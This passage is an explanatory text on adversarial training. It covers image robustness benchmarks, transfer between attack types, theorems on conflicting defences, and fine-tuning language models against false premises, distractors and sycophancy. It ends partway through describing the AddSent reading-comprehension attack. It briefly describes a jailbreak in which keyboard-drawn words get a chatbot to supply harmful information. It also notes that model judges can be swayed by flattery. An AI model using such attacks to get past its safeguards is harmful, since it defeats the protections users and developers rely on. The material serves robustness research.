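# Why fine-tuning against one kind of misleading input rarely protects against the next

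## What it means to train a model against misleading inputs

A misleading input makes a machine-learning model answer wrongly, although it would not fool a careful person. Somebody may build one on purpose. For example, an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into named classes) might recognise a photograph of a cat, but label it "toaster" after somebody adds a speckle too faint to see. A user may also stumble on a misleading input, for instance by asking a chatbot, "Why did Norway leave the European Union in 2009?" The chatbot might explain the reasons at length, even though Norway never joined.

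Developers respond to a model's failures on misleading inputs by training it further on examples of those inputs, paired with the correct answers. This usually helps with the kind of input in the examples, but it is much less certain to help with other kinds. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from research on images, where researchers can measure exactly how much an input has changed.

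### What the attacker may change

Researchers call a method of producing misleading inputs an attack, even when nobody means harm. A threat model defines what an attacker may change and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds the attacker's goal (any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer) and the attacker's knowledge. It advises assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, since a defence that works only while secret offers little security. The perturbation set is all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows.

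For images, researchers usually define that set by limiting the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the changes, ignoring sign.

A spread change of (−4, +4, −4, +4) to a four-pixel grey image moves each pixel's brightness by 4 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Its ℓ∞ size is 4, its ℓ2 size is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8, and its ℓ1 size is 16. A concentrated change of (0, 0, −8, 0) darkens only the third pixel, and its size is 8 by all three measures. An ℓ∞ limit of 4 therefore allows only the spread change, an ℓ1 limit of 8 allows only the concentrated change, and an ℓ2 limit of 8 allows both.

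The measures differ much more on real images. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each number by 8 levels, which few viewers would notice, gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 443. An attacker with that ℓ2 allowance could instead change three of the numbers from 0 to 255.

The choice of measure and limit is therefore an assumption about what counts as a small change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against mistaking that assumption for a complete account of what people perceive as similar. Many harmless-looking changes fall outside all three limits. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, alters nearly every pixel, some of them a great deal. Carlini and colleagues concede that size limits match real attackers poorly, but argue that a model which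 fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still adopts size-limited changes by a fully informed attacker as the established threat model.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to be as damaging as the threat model allows. By the account of Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, the earliest versions mixed altered images into the ordinary training data, and other researchers then recast the idea as a contest between a model and an attacker. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In words and symbols, it is:

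**minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example consists of an input x and its right answer y. δ is the change made to the input, S is the perturbation set, which contains the allowed changes, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer then tries to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimum.

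One training step shows how the two work together. A toy classifier adds the first and third pixels, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "cat" when the result is above zero. For the four-pixel image, it computes 100 − 110 + 120 − 100 = 10 and correctly answers "cat". Training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 then proceeds as follows.

1. Find the damaging change. The worst the attacker can do is lower by 4 each pixel that the classifier adds and raise by 4 each pixel that it subtracts, which is exactly the spread change. The score drops by 16, to −6.
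2. Compute the loss on the altered image, keeping the label "cat". With the common logistic loss it is about 6, against almost nothing on the original.
3. Update the weights in the direction that lowers this loss. With a step size of 0.0001, the score on the altered image rises from −6 to about −1.4. Pictures of other things in the same batch pull the weights the other way, and over many steps the training looks for a compromise.

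For such a linear model, the worst change can be calculated with a formula. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows that the damage equals the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A deep network has no such formula, so training has to search for the worst change. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the perturbation set if it has left it, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, the 2017 paper used seven steps of 2 levels each, within a limit of 8.

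The protection a model gains from training depends on how well the search finds misleading inputs. One method needs less computation because it takes a single large step instead of several small ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step images with a large perturbation limit, the networks learned to handle that narrow family of images but showed no resistance to the multi-step search, even though both methods drew from the same perturbation set. The networks had learned a shortcut, a surface feature that separates the training examples but is not what makes an input misleading. Training on one kind of attack can therefore fail against another within the same threat model.

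### Outside the perturbation set

If the search is perfect and the final loss is small, the model is guaranteed not to be fooled by any change in S on the examples used to compute the loss. But the loss doesn't measure how the model handles changes outside S, so weights that handle those changes terribly can get the same score as weights that handle them well.

In the toy example, a second classifier could look only at the third pixel, doubling its value and subtracting 230. It would also give the original image a score of 240 − 230 = 10. The spread change lowers that score by only 2 × 4 = 8, so this one-pixel classifier still answers "cat", and on this image adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 would favor it over the four-pixel classifier above. But the concentrated change lowers its score by 2 × 8 = 16, so it gets the image wrong, while the four-pixel classifier loses only 8 and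 gets it right.

Even a larger dose of the same change can undo a defence. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still read 89.3% of the digits correctly under their strongest attack within that limit. Shortly past 0.3 its accuracy dropped sharply. (The same network did keep considerable resistance to ℓ2 changes, so the absence of a guarantee does not mean the absence of protection.)

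Carlini and colleagues fairly count a defence as broken only when an attack succeeds within the limits its designers claimed. If a paper claims resistance to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack does not break the defence, but it does show that the defence may be of limited use in practice.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, make the same point using two threat models, the "source" that the developer trains against and the "target" that the attacker uses. If the source's perturbation set contains the target's, a small worst-case loss on the source guarantees a small one on the target. If the target's set contains the source's set and more, the worst-case loss can only stay equal or grow, and the developer can't tell from the training by how much. Many pairs of attacks fit neither description. On the toy image, the ℓ∞ limit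 of 4 and the ℓ1 limit of 8 overlap, but each allows changes that the other forbids, so containment can't be used to infer the worst-case loss under one from the loss under the other.

### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model first learns from a huge collection of writing to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Fine-tuning is further training that turns this predictor into something that answers questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides fine-tuning into three methods.

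In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs the question about Norway with a good reply ("Norway has never been a member"), and training makes each token of that reply more probable after that question. The loss normally covers only the reply, so the model learns to respond to such prompts rather than to write them.

In preference training, a rater sees two replies and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. The language model then generates new answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model. It trains the language model directly to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

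Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. Training makes successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, notes that preference methods use a model as the judge, and padding or flattery can raise the score it gives. Verifiable rewards avoid this weakness, but few programs can check a reply to the Norway question. For scale, Lambert describes an open recipe, Tülu 3, that used about a million example answers, about a million comparisons and some ten thousand checkable prompts.

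In their plain form, none of these methods contains the inner maximum. They average over the collected prompts without searching for the worst prompt of each kind. The collection also has no stated boundary, so a developer who fine-tunes on five thousand false questions about history has no defined set S that shows whether false questions about medicine are covered. Lambert reports that preference training carries over across domains far better than training on example answers, but that claim is about tasks in general, not misleading inputs.

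### How text misleads

It is harder to set clear limits on how much an input can be altered for text than for images. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names two obstacles in its catalogue of attacks: text is made of discrete units, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened, and an altered text has to keep its meaning. Its example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A chatbot blocks a forbidden word in plain English but supplies the harmful information when the user draws the word with keyboard characters, which changes how the prompt looks but not what it means.

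For questions of fact, it helps to sort misleading text by how a careful reader would respond to it. The examples below are all about Australia, whose capital is Canberra.

| Kind | Example | What a careful reader does |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "When did Sydney become the capital?" | Corrects the premise |
| Irrelevant passage | "What is the capital?", after a paragraph about the Sydney Opera House | Ignores the passage |
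| False passage | The same question, after a text stating that the capital moved to Melbourne in 2019 | Notices the conflict and points it out |
| User pressure | The model has answered "Canberra", and the user insists that it is Sydney | Keeps the answer |
| Question beyond the model's knowledge | "How many people had lunch in Canberra yesterday?" | Says that the number is unknown |

A distractor is irrelevant text that draws a model to a wrong answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the question cannot be answered. Any of the five kinds of misleading input can lead to a hallucination, a confident statement that is false or that the supplied material does not support. Studies often count only one of these two types of error. Türkoğlu cites tests in which hallucination meant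 adding information absent from a given text. GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned with human feedback, in 21%. Those figures do not measure how often either model invents a fact when it has no text to work from.

As the right-hand column of the table shows, the right response to one kind of misleading input can be wrong for another. Training on questions beyond the model's knowledge rewards "I don't know", which is the wrong reply to an easy question with a distractor in front of it. Training on false passages rewards distrust of supplied documents, but most people who supply a document want the model to use it. The kinds also differ in whether the misleading part can be removed to leave a clean prompt. Researchers can delete an irrelevant passage, a false passage or a user's insistence and see what the model would have answered otherwise. Consistency training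 teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading addition as it does without it, but the question about when Sydney became the capital has no addition to delete.

### Reading a transfer table

A training attack is a kind of misleading input used in training the defence. A held-out attack is one that the developer keeps out of training and tuning and uses only for testing. The second condition is easy to break: a developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on rotated images has tuned on rotation. Transfer is the change in resistance to a held-out attack that comes from training on another attack. (Security researchers also use the word for an attack built on one model that fools a different model, which is another matter.)

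A table is the natural way to show transfer, with training attacks down the side and test attacks across the top. The figures here are invented. The three single-attack columns show robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly when the attack is applied.

| Trained on | No attack | Faint noise | Few-pixel change | Rotation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 95% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 2% |
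| Faint noise | 86% | **52%** | 24% | 22% | 12% |
| Few-pixel change | 88% | 12% | **58%** | 31% | 9% |
| Rotation | 93% | 6% | 11% | **75%** | 4% |

The bold diagonal shows each defence against the attack it trained on. These figures tend to come first in a paper announcing a defence, but they don't measure transfer. Transfer is the difference between an off-diagonal cell and the top row of its column, which gives the accuracy of the undefended model. Training on faint noise raises accuracy under few-pixel changes from 10% to 24%, a transfer of 14 points. Training directly on few-pixel changes gains 48 points, so less than a third of the possible benefit carries over. Under rotation, the model trained on faint noise does worse than the undefended model, with an accuracy of 22% compared with 30%.

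The last column gives union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model answers correctly under every attack in the list. It is the only column that measures the model's accuracy against an attacker who can choose among those attacks. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy in its row, and it is usually lower because different attacks cause errors on different images.

The column without an attack helps keep a useless model from looking robust, which is a serious risk with language models. A model that abstains from every question would score 100% on unanswerable ones. A table for text therefore needs a column for ordinary, answerable questions alongside the misleading ones.

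Testing how training against even one attack affects a model's performance on other inputs takes many measurements. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained image models on ℓ∞ changes only and tested them on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, on common distortions such as blur and snow, and on clean images. It made 7,200 measurements across six image datasets and 240 combinations of starting model and training method.

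Researchers have measured tables for image attacks and, less completely, for kinds of misleading text. The off-diagonal cells, which show how a model trained against one attack handles another, include both good and bad results. A developer needs to know when training against one attack will protect against another, and whether anyone can tell before the new attack arrives, since the attack that matters most may not be in the tables yet.

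## How far image defences carry over, and why they can conflict

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured one of the first large transfer tables for photographs. They took 100 classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, against five kinds of attack. Three limited the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of the change. The fourth altered the numbers that the JPEG format stores for a compressed picture, so each change spread over a small block of pixels. The fifth, elastic deformation, smoothly warped the picture by moving pixels short distances. Each kind came in six or seven sizes, each double the one before, for 32 attacks in all.

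Training against elastic deformation gave the clearest case of harm. Training with a limit of 4 or more (a limit of 4 lets pixels move by up to about four places) generally raised accuracy under elastic deformations of that size, but it lowered accuracy under all the other attacks. Kang and colleagues were not sure they had found the worst elastic deformations, even with three times as many search steps as they gave the other attacks. A better search might change the figures but seems unlikely to turn the harm into a benefit.

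In the table, networks trained on ℓ2 changes did slightly worse under ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained on ℓ∞ changes, but better under every other attack. This held for every size of ℓ∞ change at which ℓ∞ training helped, so it did not depend on how ℓ2 sizes are matched to ℓ∞ sizes.

Most comparisons are harder to interpret, because the result can change with the size of the attack. Even an undefended network can withstand a very small attack, so any defence appears to transfer. No defence appears to transfer when the attack is so large that every network fails. Kang and colleagues therefore proposed a range of sizes for each attack. The range starts at a size that a network trained on that attack can handle almost as well as clean images, and it ends where the attack either defeats such training or starts to confuse people. When they deliberately cut the ranges short, the ℓ1 and elastic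 attacks looked stronger than they had in the full table.

### Attacks kept out of training

The same group then built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries"), a benchmark of held-out attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, which has six attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic deformation, JPEG changes, simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped texture known as Gabor noise. These are worst-case attacks. The snow attack, for instance, searches for the flake brightness and direction that do the most damage, and its light, optimised flurries caused more errors than heavy random snowfall did.

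The benchmark scores networks in a way that makes attacks of different strengths comparable. For each attack, it sums a network's accuracy over six attack sizes, divides by the best accuracy that training directly on that attack achieves, and multiplies by 100. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance. The last column below averages this score over the six held-out attacks.

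| Training | Accuracy, no attack | ℓ∞ score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

A good deal of protection carries over here. Training on ℓ∞ changes up to 4 triples the held-out score. But raising the limit from 4 to 32 lowers the held-out score by more than 10 points, even as the ℓ∞ score rises by 16. A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ column would choose the limit of 16 and lose accuracy on clean images and unfamiliar attacks. ℓ2 training did best, improving results against every held-out attack except fog, but its score of 50.7 is only about half of what training on each attack would have achieved.

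Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a much later version of the same paper, which includes models from 2023. The new benchmark has nineteen attacks outside the ℓp family of limits, which includes ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and eighteen of these attacks are new. One overlays rings like wood grain, another scatters coloured polygons, and another imitates a glitching screen. The main score, simpler than before, is the average robust accuracy over eight core attacks. A study with human viewers confirmed that the pictures remain recognisable at the attack strength used. The test uses all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the figures are much lower.

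| Model | No attack | Average of eight | JPEG | Elastic | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |
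| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because it scores 13.9%, against 10.0% for ℓ∞ training. That advice seems less general when the results are broken down by attack, because nearly all of the advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%. A developer who expects polygons or Gabor noise has no reason here to prefer one to the other.

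DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images without any attacks, scores best. ConvNeXt-V2-large, another modern network, scores 19.2% even though the ordinary ℓ∞ attack reduces its score to zero. A network can evidently resist other kinds of change without resisting ℓ∞ changes. These rows do not isolate a cause, since the networks differ in size, design and data. Two generations of ConvNeXt with 198 million weights each allow a fairer comparison. The later one, which adds self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and a new internal layer, scores 19.1%, while the earlier one scores 10.6%.

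All these figures are averages, and union accuracy is even lower. For the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 it is at most 0.3%, the polygon result, and for DINOv2 it is at most 14.2%, the snow result.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found the same gap in two versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, after adversarial training with a small ℓ∞ limit. It tested universal attacks, in which a single change misleads the model on many different pictures. Training protected both versions against universal ℓ∞ changes, but they stayed vulnerable to ℓ2 changes and to patches, which are small areas of the picture that the attacker can repaint freely.

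How much protection carries over depends on more than the attack used in training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trained all its networks on ℓ∞ changes and compared the other choices a developer makes. Convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, often did best across the paper's mix of familiar and unfamiliar attacks, provided they had first been trained on a large labelled collection. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs for the original and altered images, did better overall than the standard method. For a developer with little computing power, the best option was to start from a network that had already been through adversarial training.

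### Training on natural distortions

Distorting training images at random, in ways that cameras and weather might, takes less computation than adversarial training. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, compared the two approaches in 320 experiments on five image collections. They used random elastic stretching, a large dot covering part of the picture, Gaussian noise (independent random changes to each pixel), a wave-like warp, faded colour and blur. To make the comparison fair, they set each distortion, and an ℓ∞ attack, to a strength that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten percentage points.

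Training on any one of the six distortions helped against the ℓ∞ attack. On photographs of birds and of cars it recovered the full ten points, and on two collections with many animal and object classes it cut the loss to two or three points. Stretching, the dot and the wave also protected against most of the other distortions, while Gaussian noise protected least. But networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack did worse on distorted pictures than networks with no defence, and in some cases the ten-point loss doubled.

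Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, repeated the comparison with a sixth image collection and a slightly different recipe, training the network first on clean images and then on clean and distorted images together. Training on distortions again brought broad benefits, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 93.2% to as much as 95.0%. The harm from ℓ∞ training depended on the task, appearing where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as 200 species of bird. On STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, ℓ∞ training helped against all the distortions, though less than training on distortions did.

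Elastic stretching succeeded for Gulshad and colleagues, whereas elastic training damaged everything else for Kang and colleagues. Kang and colleagues used the worst deformation that a search could find, at sizes up to 16, and trained the network only on attacked images. Gulshad and colleagues used mild random stretching and included clean images in the training. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and neither experiment separates them.

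The ImageNet-UA results are a harder test of random distortions. In the original version, Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of a picture, raised the held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. ℓ2 training reached 50.7. In the rebuilt version, AugMix combined with a related method raised the average only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Random distortions seem to be more useful as a supplement to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which mixes other patterns into the training pictures. PixMix alone scored 15.0%, ℓ∞ training with a limit of 8 levels scored 41.4%, and the two together scored 47.4%.

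### Tests that flatter a defence

The optimistic results on natural distortions rest on weak attacks. The ℓ∞ attack that lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by ten points is far milder than the usual one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) allowed ℓ∞ changes of 4 levels on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.7% to zero. A network that recovers ten points under a mild attack may still have zero accuracy under a standard one.

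Attacks matched by the damage they do can change pictures by very different amounts. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, the mean squared difference between clean and altered pictures was 0.02 for the ℓ∞ attack and about 603 for the wave attack. Training on such small ℓ∞ changes may teach a network little that helps against a visible warp, so ℓ∞ training with larger limits might not fail as it did in these experiments.

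A test attack can also be weak because its search fails. Mądry and colleagues had reported considerable ℓ2 resistance in a network they trained on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh trained a similar network, and at first they got a similar result. Under projected gradient descent, it still read 78.1% of the digits correctly after ℓ2 changes of up to 2. When they used a search that does not follow gradients (the slopes an attacker uses to decide which way to shift each pixel), accuracy dropped to 14.0%. It dropped to 11.3% when they kept the best attack for each digit. An ordinary network gets 8.5%, so almost no protection had carried over.

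The cause was visible in the network's first layer. Pictures of digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, with values of 0 and 1. The network had learned filters that do not respond to a pixel until its value passes 0.3, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel past that value. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can push a few pixels well past 0.3, but the gradient does not lead a search to this attack, because slightly brightening a black pixel does not change the network's output. Researchers call this gradient masking. An off-diagonal cell in a transfer table can therefore look good merely because the search missed attacks that exist.

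*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) documents another way to overstate a defence's robustness, which is to test each network only on the attack it trained on. By that standard, an ℓ∞-trained network looked the most robust of its group, partly because its attack was weak. At the same nominal size, the ℓ∞ attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points, while a one-step gradient attack lowered it by 23.2. Under a very large one-step attack, the ℓ∞-trained network was no longer the most robust. It lost 72.1 points, compared with 32.6 for a network trained on the one-step attack and 85.6 for the undefended network.

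The same work measured how far the attack moved each network's internal representation of a picture. Training on ℓ∞ changes cut that movement by more than a quarter, from 0.414 to 0.300, but cut the loss of accuracy by only about a sixth. Some of the protection that carries over may therefore make the internal representation more stable, but not enough to keep the network's answers correct.

### A problem where two defences must conflict

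These measurements do not explain why training against one attack can make another more dangerous. The cause could be an unlucky training run or a network that is too small, but it could also be the classification problem itself. Tramèr and Boneh analysed a simple problem in which no classifier can resist both of two attacks.

Each input belongs to class +1 or −1, with equal probability. It has one strong feature, x0, which equals the class most of the time and the opposite class otherwise. It also has d weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the class. Here η is small and equals α/√d for some constant α.

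For example, if d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. We also assume that x0 is correct 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its sign matches the class only 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 is informative. For class +1, the sum has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. Zero is two standard deviations below that mean, so the sum has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

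Now let an attacker make either an ℓ1 change of up to 2 or an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.04.

Against a classifier that sums the weak features, the ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by at most 2. The mean drops from 200 to 198, and accuracy falls only slightly, to 97.6%. The ℓ∞ attacker can subtract only 0.04 from each feature, but it can do this to all 10,000 features, which lowers the sum by 400. The mean drops to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

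A classifier that looks only at x0 has the opposite weakness. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 can't turn +1 into a negative number, so accuracy stays at 95%. The ℓ1 attacker can apply the whole allowed change to x0 and turn +1 into −1. The attacker leaves x0 alone where it was already wrong, so accuracy is zero.

With no attacker, the best rule uses all the evidence. It multiplies x0 by about 74, adds the sum of the weak features, and is right 99.2% of the time, but that accuracy does not show how well it would resist an attack.

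| Classifier | No attack | ℓ1 change of 2 | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | Average error under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 50.1% |
| x0 only | 95% | 0% | 95% | 52.5% |
| Best mixture without an attacker | 99.2% | 87% | 9% | 52% |

The mixture leans mostly on the weak features, so it inherits most of their weakness. All three classifiers have an average error just above one half. Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh states that this is no accident:

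**For any classifier, the average of its error under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and its error under ℓ1 changes of up to 2 is at least 1/2.**

A classifier that always answers "+1" achieves exactly one half. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations. The proof needs only two particular attacks.

1. Take an input of class +1. The ℓ∞ attacker leaves x0 alone and subtracts 0.04 from every weak feature. The result has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1, since their mean is now −0.02.
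2. Take an input of class −1. The ℓ1 attacker reverses the sign of x0, at a cost of 2, and leaves the weak features alone. This result, too, has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.
3. The two results follow the same probability distribution, so a classifier must answer "+1" equally often on both. If it does so with probability p, it is right with probability p on inputs that began in class +1 and 1 − p on inputs that began in class −1.
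4. The same argument works with the classes swapped. Adding up the cases, accuracy under this ℓ∞ attack and accuracy under this ℓ1 attack sum to exactly 1. The worst allowed changes can only do more harm, so the average error is at least one half.

The attacks leave nothing in the input that distinguishes the classes, so union accuracy can't exceed 50%, even with more data, a bigger network or a better training method.

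### Rotations and shifts

Theorem 2 extends the conflict to attacks that move a picture instead of changing its brightness. The features are laid out on a grid, like pixels. A small rotation or shift can do harm only by moving x0, because the weak features are interchangeable and their sum stays the same wherever they go. Shifting by up to three pixels in each direction, for example, can put x0 in any of 7 × 7 = 49 places. For the proof, Tramèr and Boneh also add a little noise to x0, so that it varies around the class label, +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1/α, which is 0.5 in the example.

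The attacker can now hide the strong feature, x0, among its neighbours. If a classifier ignores every position x0 could occupy and sums the remaining weak features, the ℓ∞ attack defeats it. If it instead relies on x0 to resist the ℓ∞ attack, it has to locate x0 among those positions. The theorem shows that the average error under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions x0 can occupy.

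That term still matters when there are only 49 places. A numerical estimate for α = 2 and at least 200 weak features puts the average error of any single classifier at about 42.5% or more. Yet one classifier can keep its error below 10% under the ℓ∞ attack, and a different one can do the same under shifts.

### What the theorems leave open

The conflict depends on the sizes of the attacks. Suppose that the ℓ∞ limit falls from 0.04 to 0.03, while the ℓ1 limit rises from 2 to 3 and x0 is correct 97.7% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh prove that some classifier has an error of at most 35% even when the attacker chooses between the attacks for each input. The classifier gives the sign of x0 a fixed weight, ignoring its size, and adds the evidence from the weak features. The ℓ1 attacker therefore gains nothing by pushing x0 far past zero, and using the rest of the limit on the weak features has almost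 no effect. The ℓ∞ attacker can no longer reverse the weak features strongly enough to outweigh x0 most of the time.

This resistance disappears again if the attacker can combine smaller amounts of both. Subtracting 0.02 from every weak feature and 1 from x0 turns a typical input of class +1 into noise centred on zero, so no classifier can recover the class.

The dependence on size may explain the ImageNet-UA curve, where ℓ∞ training helped against held-out attacks up to a limit of about 4 and then helped less and less. Mild training may lead a network to drop features that almost any attack can overturn. More severe training may lead it to rely on a few features that survive ℓ∞ changes but are easy to cover or move. Nobody has shown that this happens in those networks.

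The larger doubt is whether photographs resemble the toy problem. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and need not show that the trade-off is inevitable in practice. They suggest a weaker link, that today's networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties of the weak features. There is also reason to expect a milder trade-off with real pictures. In the toy problem, the attacks erase the evidence of the class, so nobody could recover it. A misleading picture, by definition here, would not fool a careful person, so it must still contain evidence that a network could learn to use.

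Real networks show a partial trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh allowed each colour value in an image to change by up to 4 levels (ℓ∞), or all the values together to change by up to 2,000 levels in total (ℓ1).

| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

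If the two attacks were mutually exclusive here, the ℓ1-trained network could not score well in both columns. In fact it gets three-quarters of the ℓ∞ protection that training directly on ℓ∞ changes provides. Transfer the other way is much poorer, at about a quarter. A developer who had to pick one of these two training attacks would do better with ℓ1, even though the ℓ∞-trained network has the highest single robust accuracy in the table. (Training on both attacks at once does better than either alone, but it costs more and still falls short of what separate networks achieve.)

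The results for rotations and shifts fit the theorem much more closely. When Tramèr and Boneh rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, the ℓ∞-trained network got about 9% right, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts got more than 80% of those pictures right, but none under the ℓ∞ attack.

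## What language models learn from one kind of misleading passage

The image network that ignored any change smaller than 0.3 had learned a shortcut. Language models also learn shortcuts, often simple enough to describe in a few words.

Suppose a developer collects several thousand reading questions, adds a false sentence to each passage, and trains a model to answer correctly anyway. The developer hopes the model will learn to check whether each sentence is relevant to the question, but the loss measures only the answers. If a program wrote all the false sentences and always put them last, the model can do just as well by ignoring the last sentence. Training rewards any feature that separates the false sentences from the genuine ones, and the easiest feature to learn is often an accident of how someone made the examples.

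Once a model has learned a shortcut that works, further training does little to make it learn anything else. Under the usual loss, a training step raises the true answer's score in proportion to the probability that answer still lacks. If the model gives the true and false answers a probability of 50% each, the missing probability is 0.5. If a shortcut lifts the true answer to 99%, only 0.01 is missing, and the increase is a fiftieth as large. Only examples on which the shortcut fails still change the model much, and a training set made with a single method contains few of them.

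### A false sentence in a fixed place

The classic demonstration is *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). It uses SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of words from the paragraph. The paper's attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but answers a different one.

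1. Alter the question. A program swaps names and numbers for similar ones and some other words for their opposites, so a question about ABC's domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC's foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list. For a person it is "Jeff Dean", and for this question it is "Central Park".
3. Join the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
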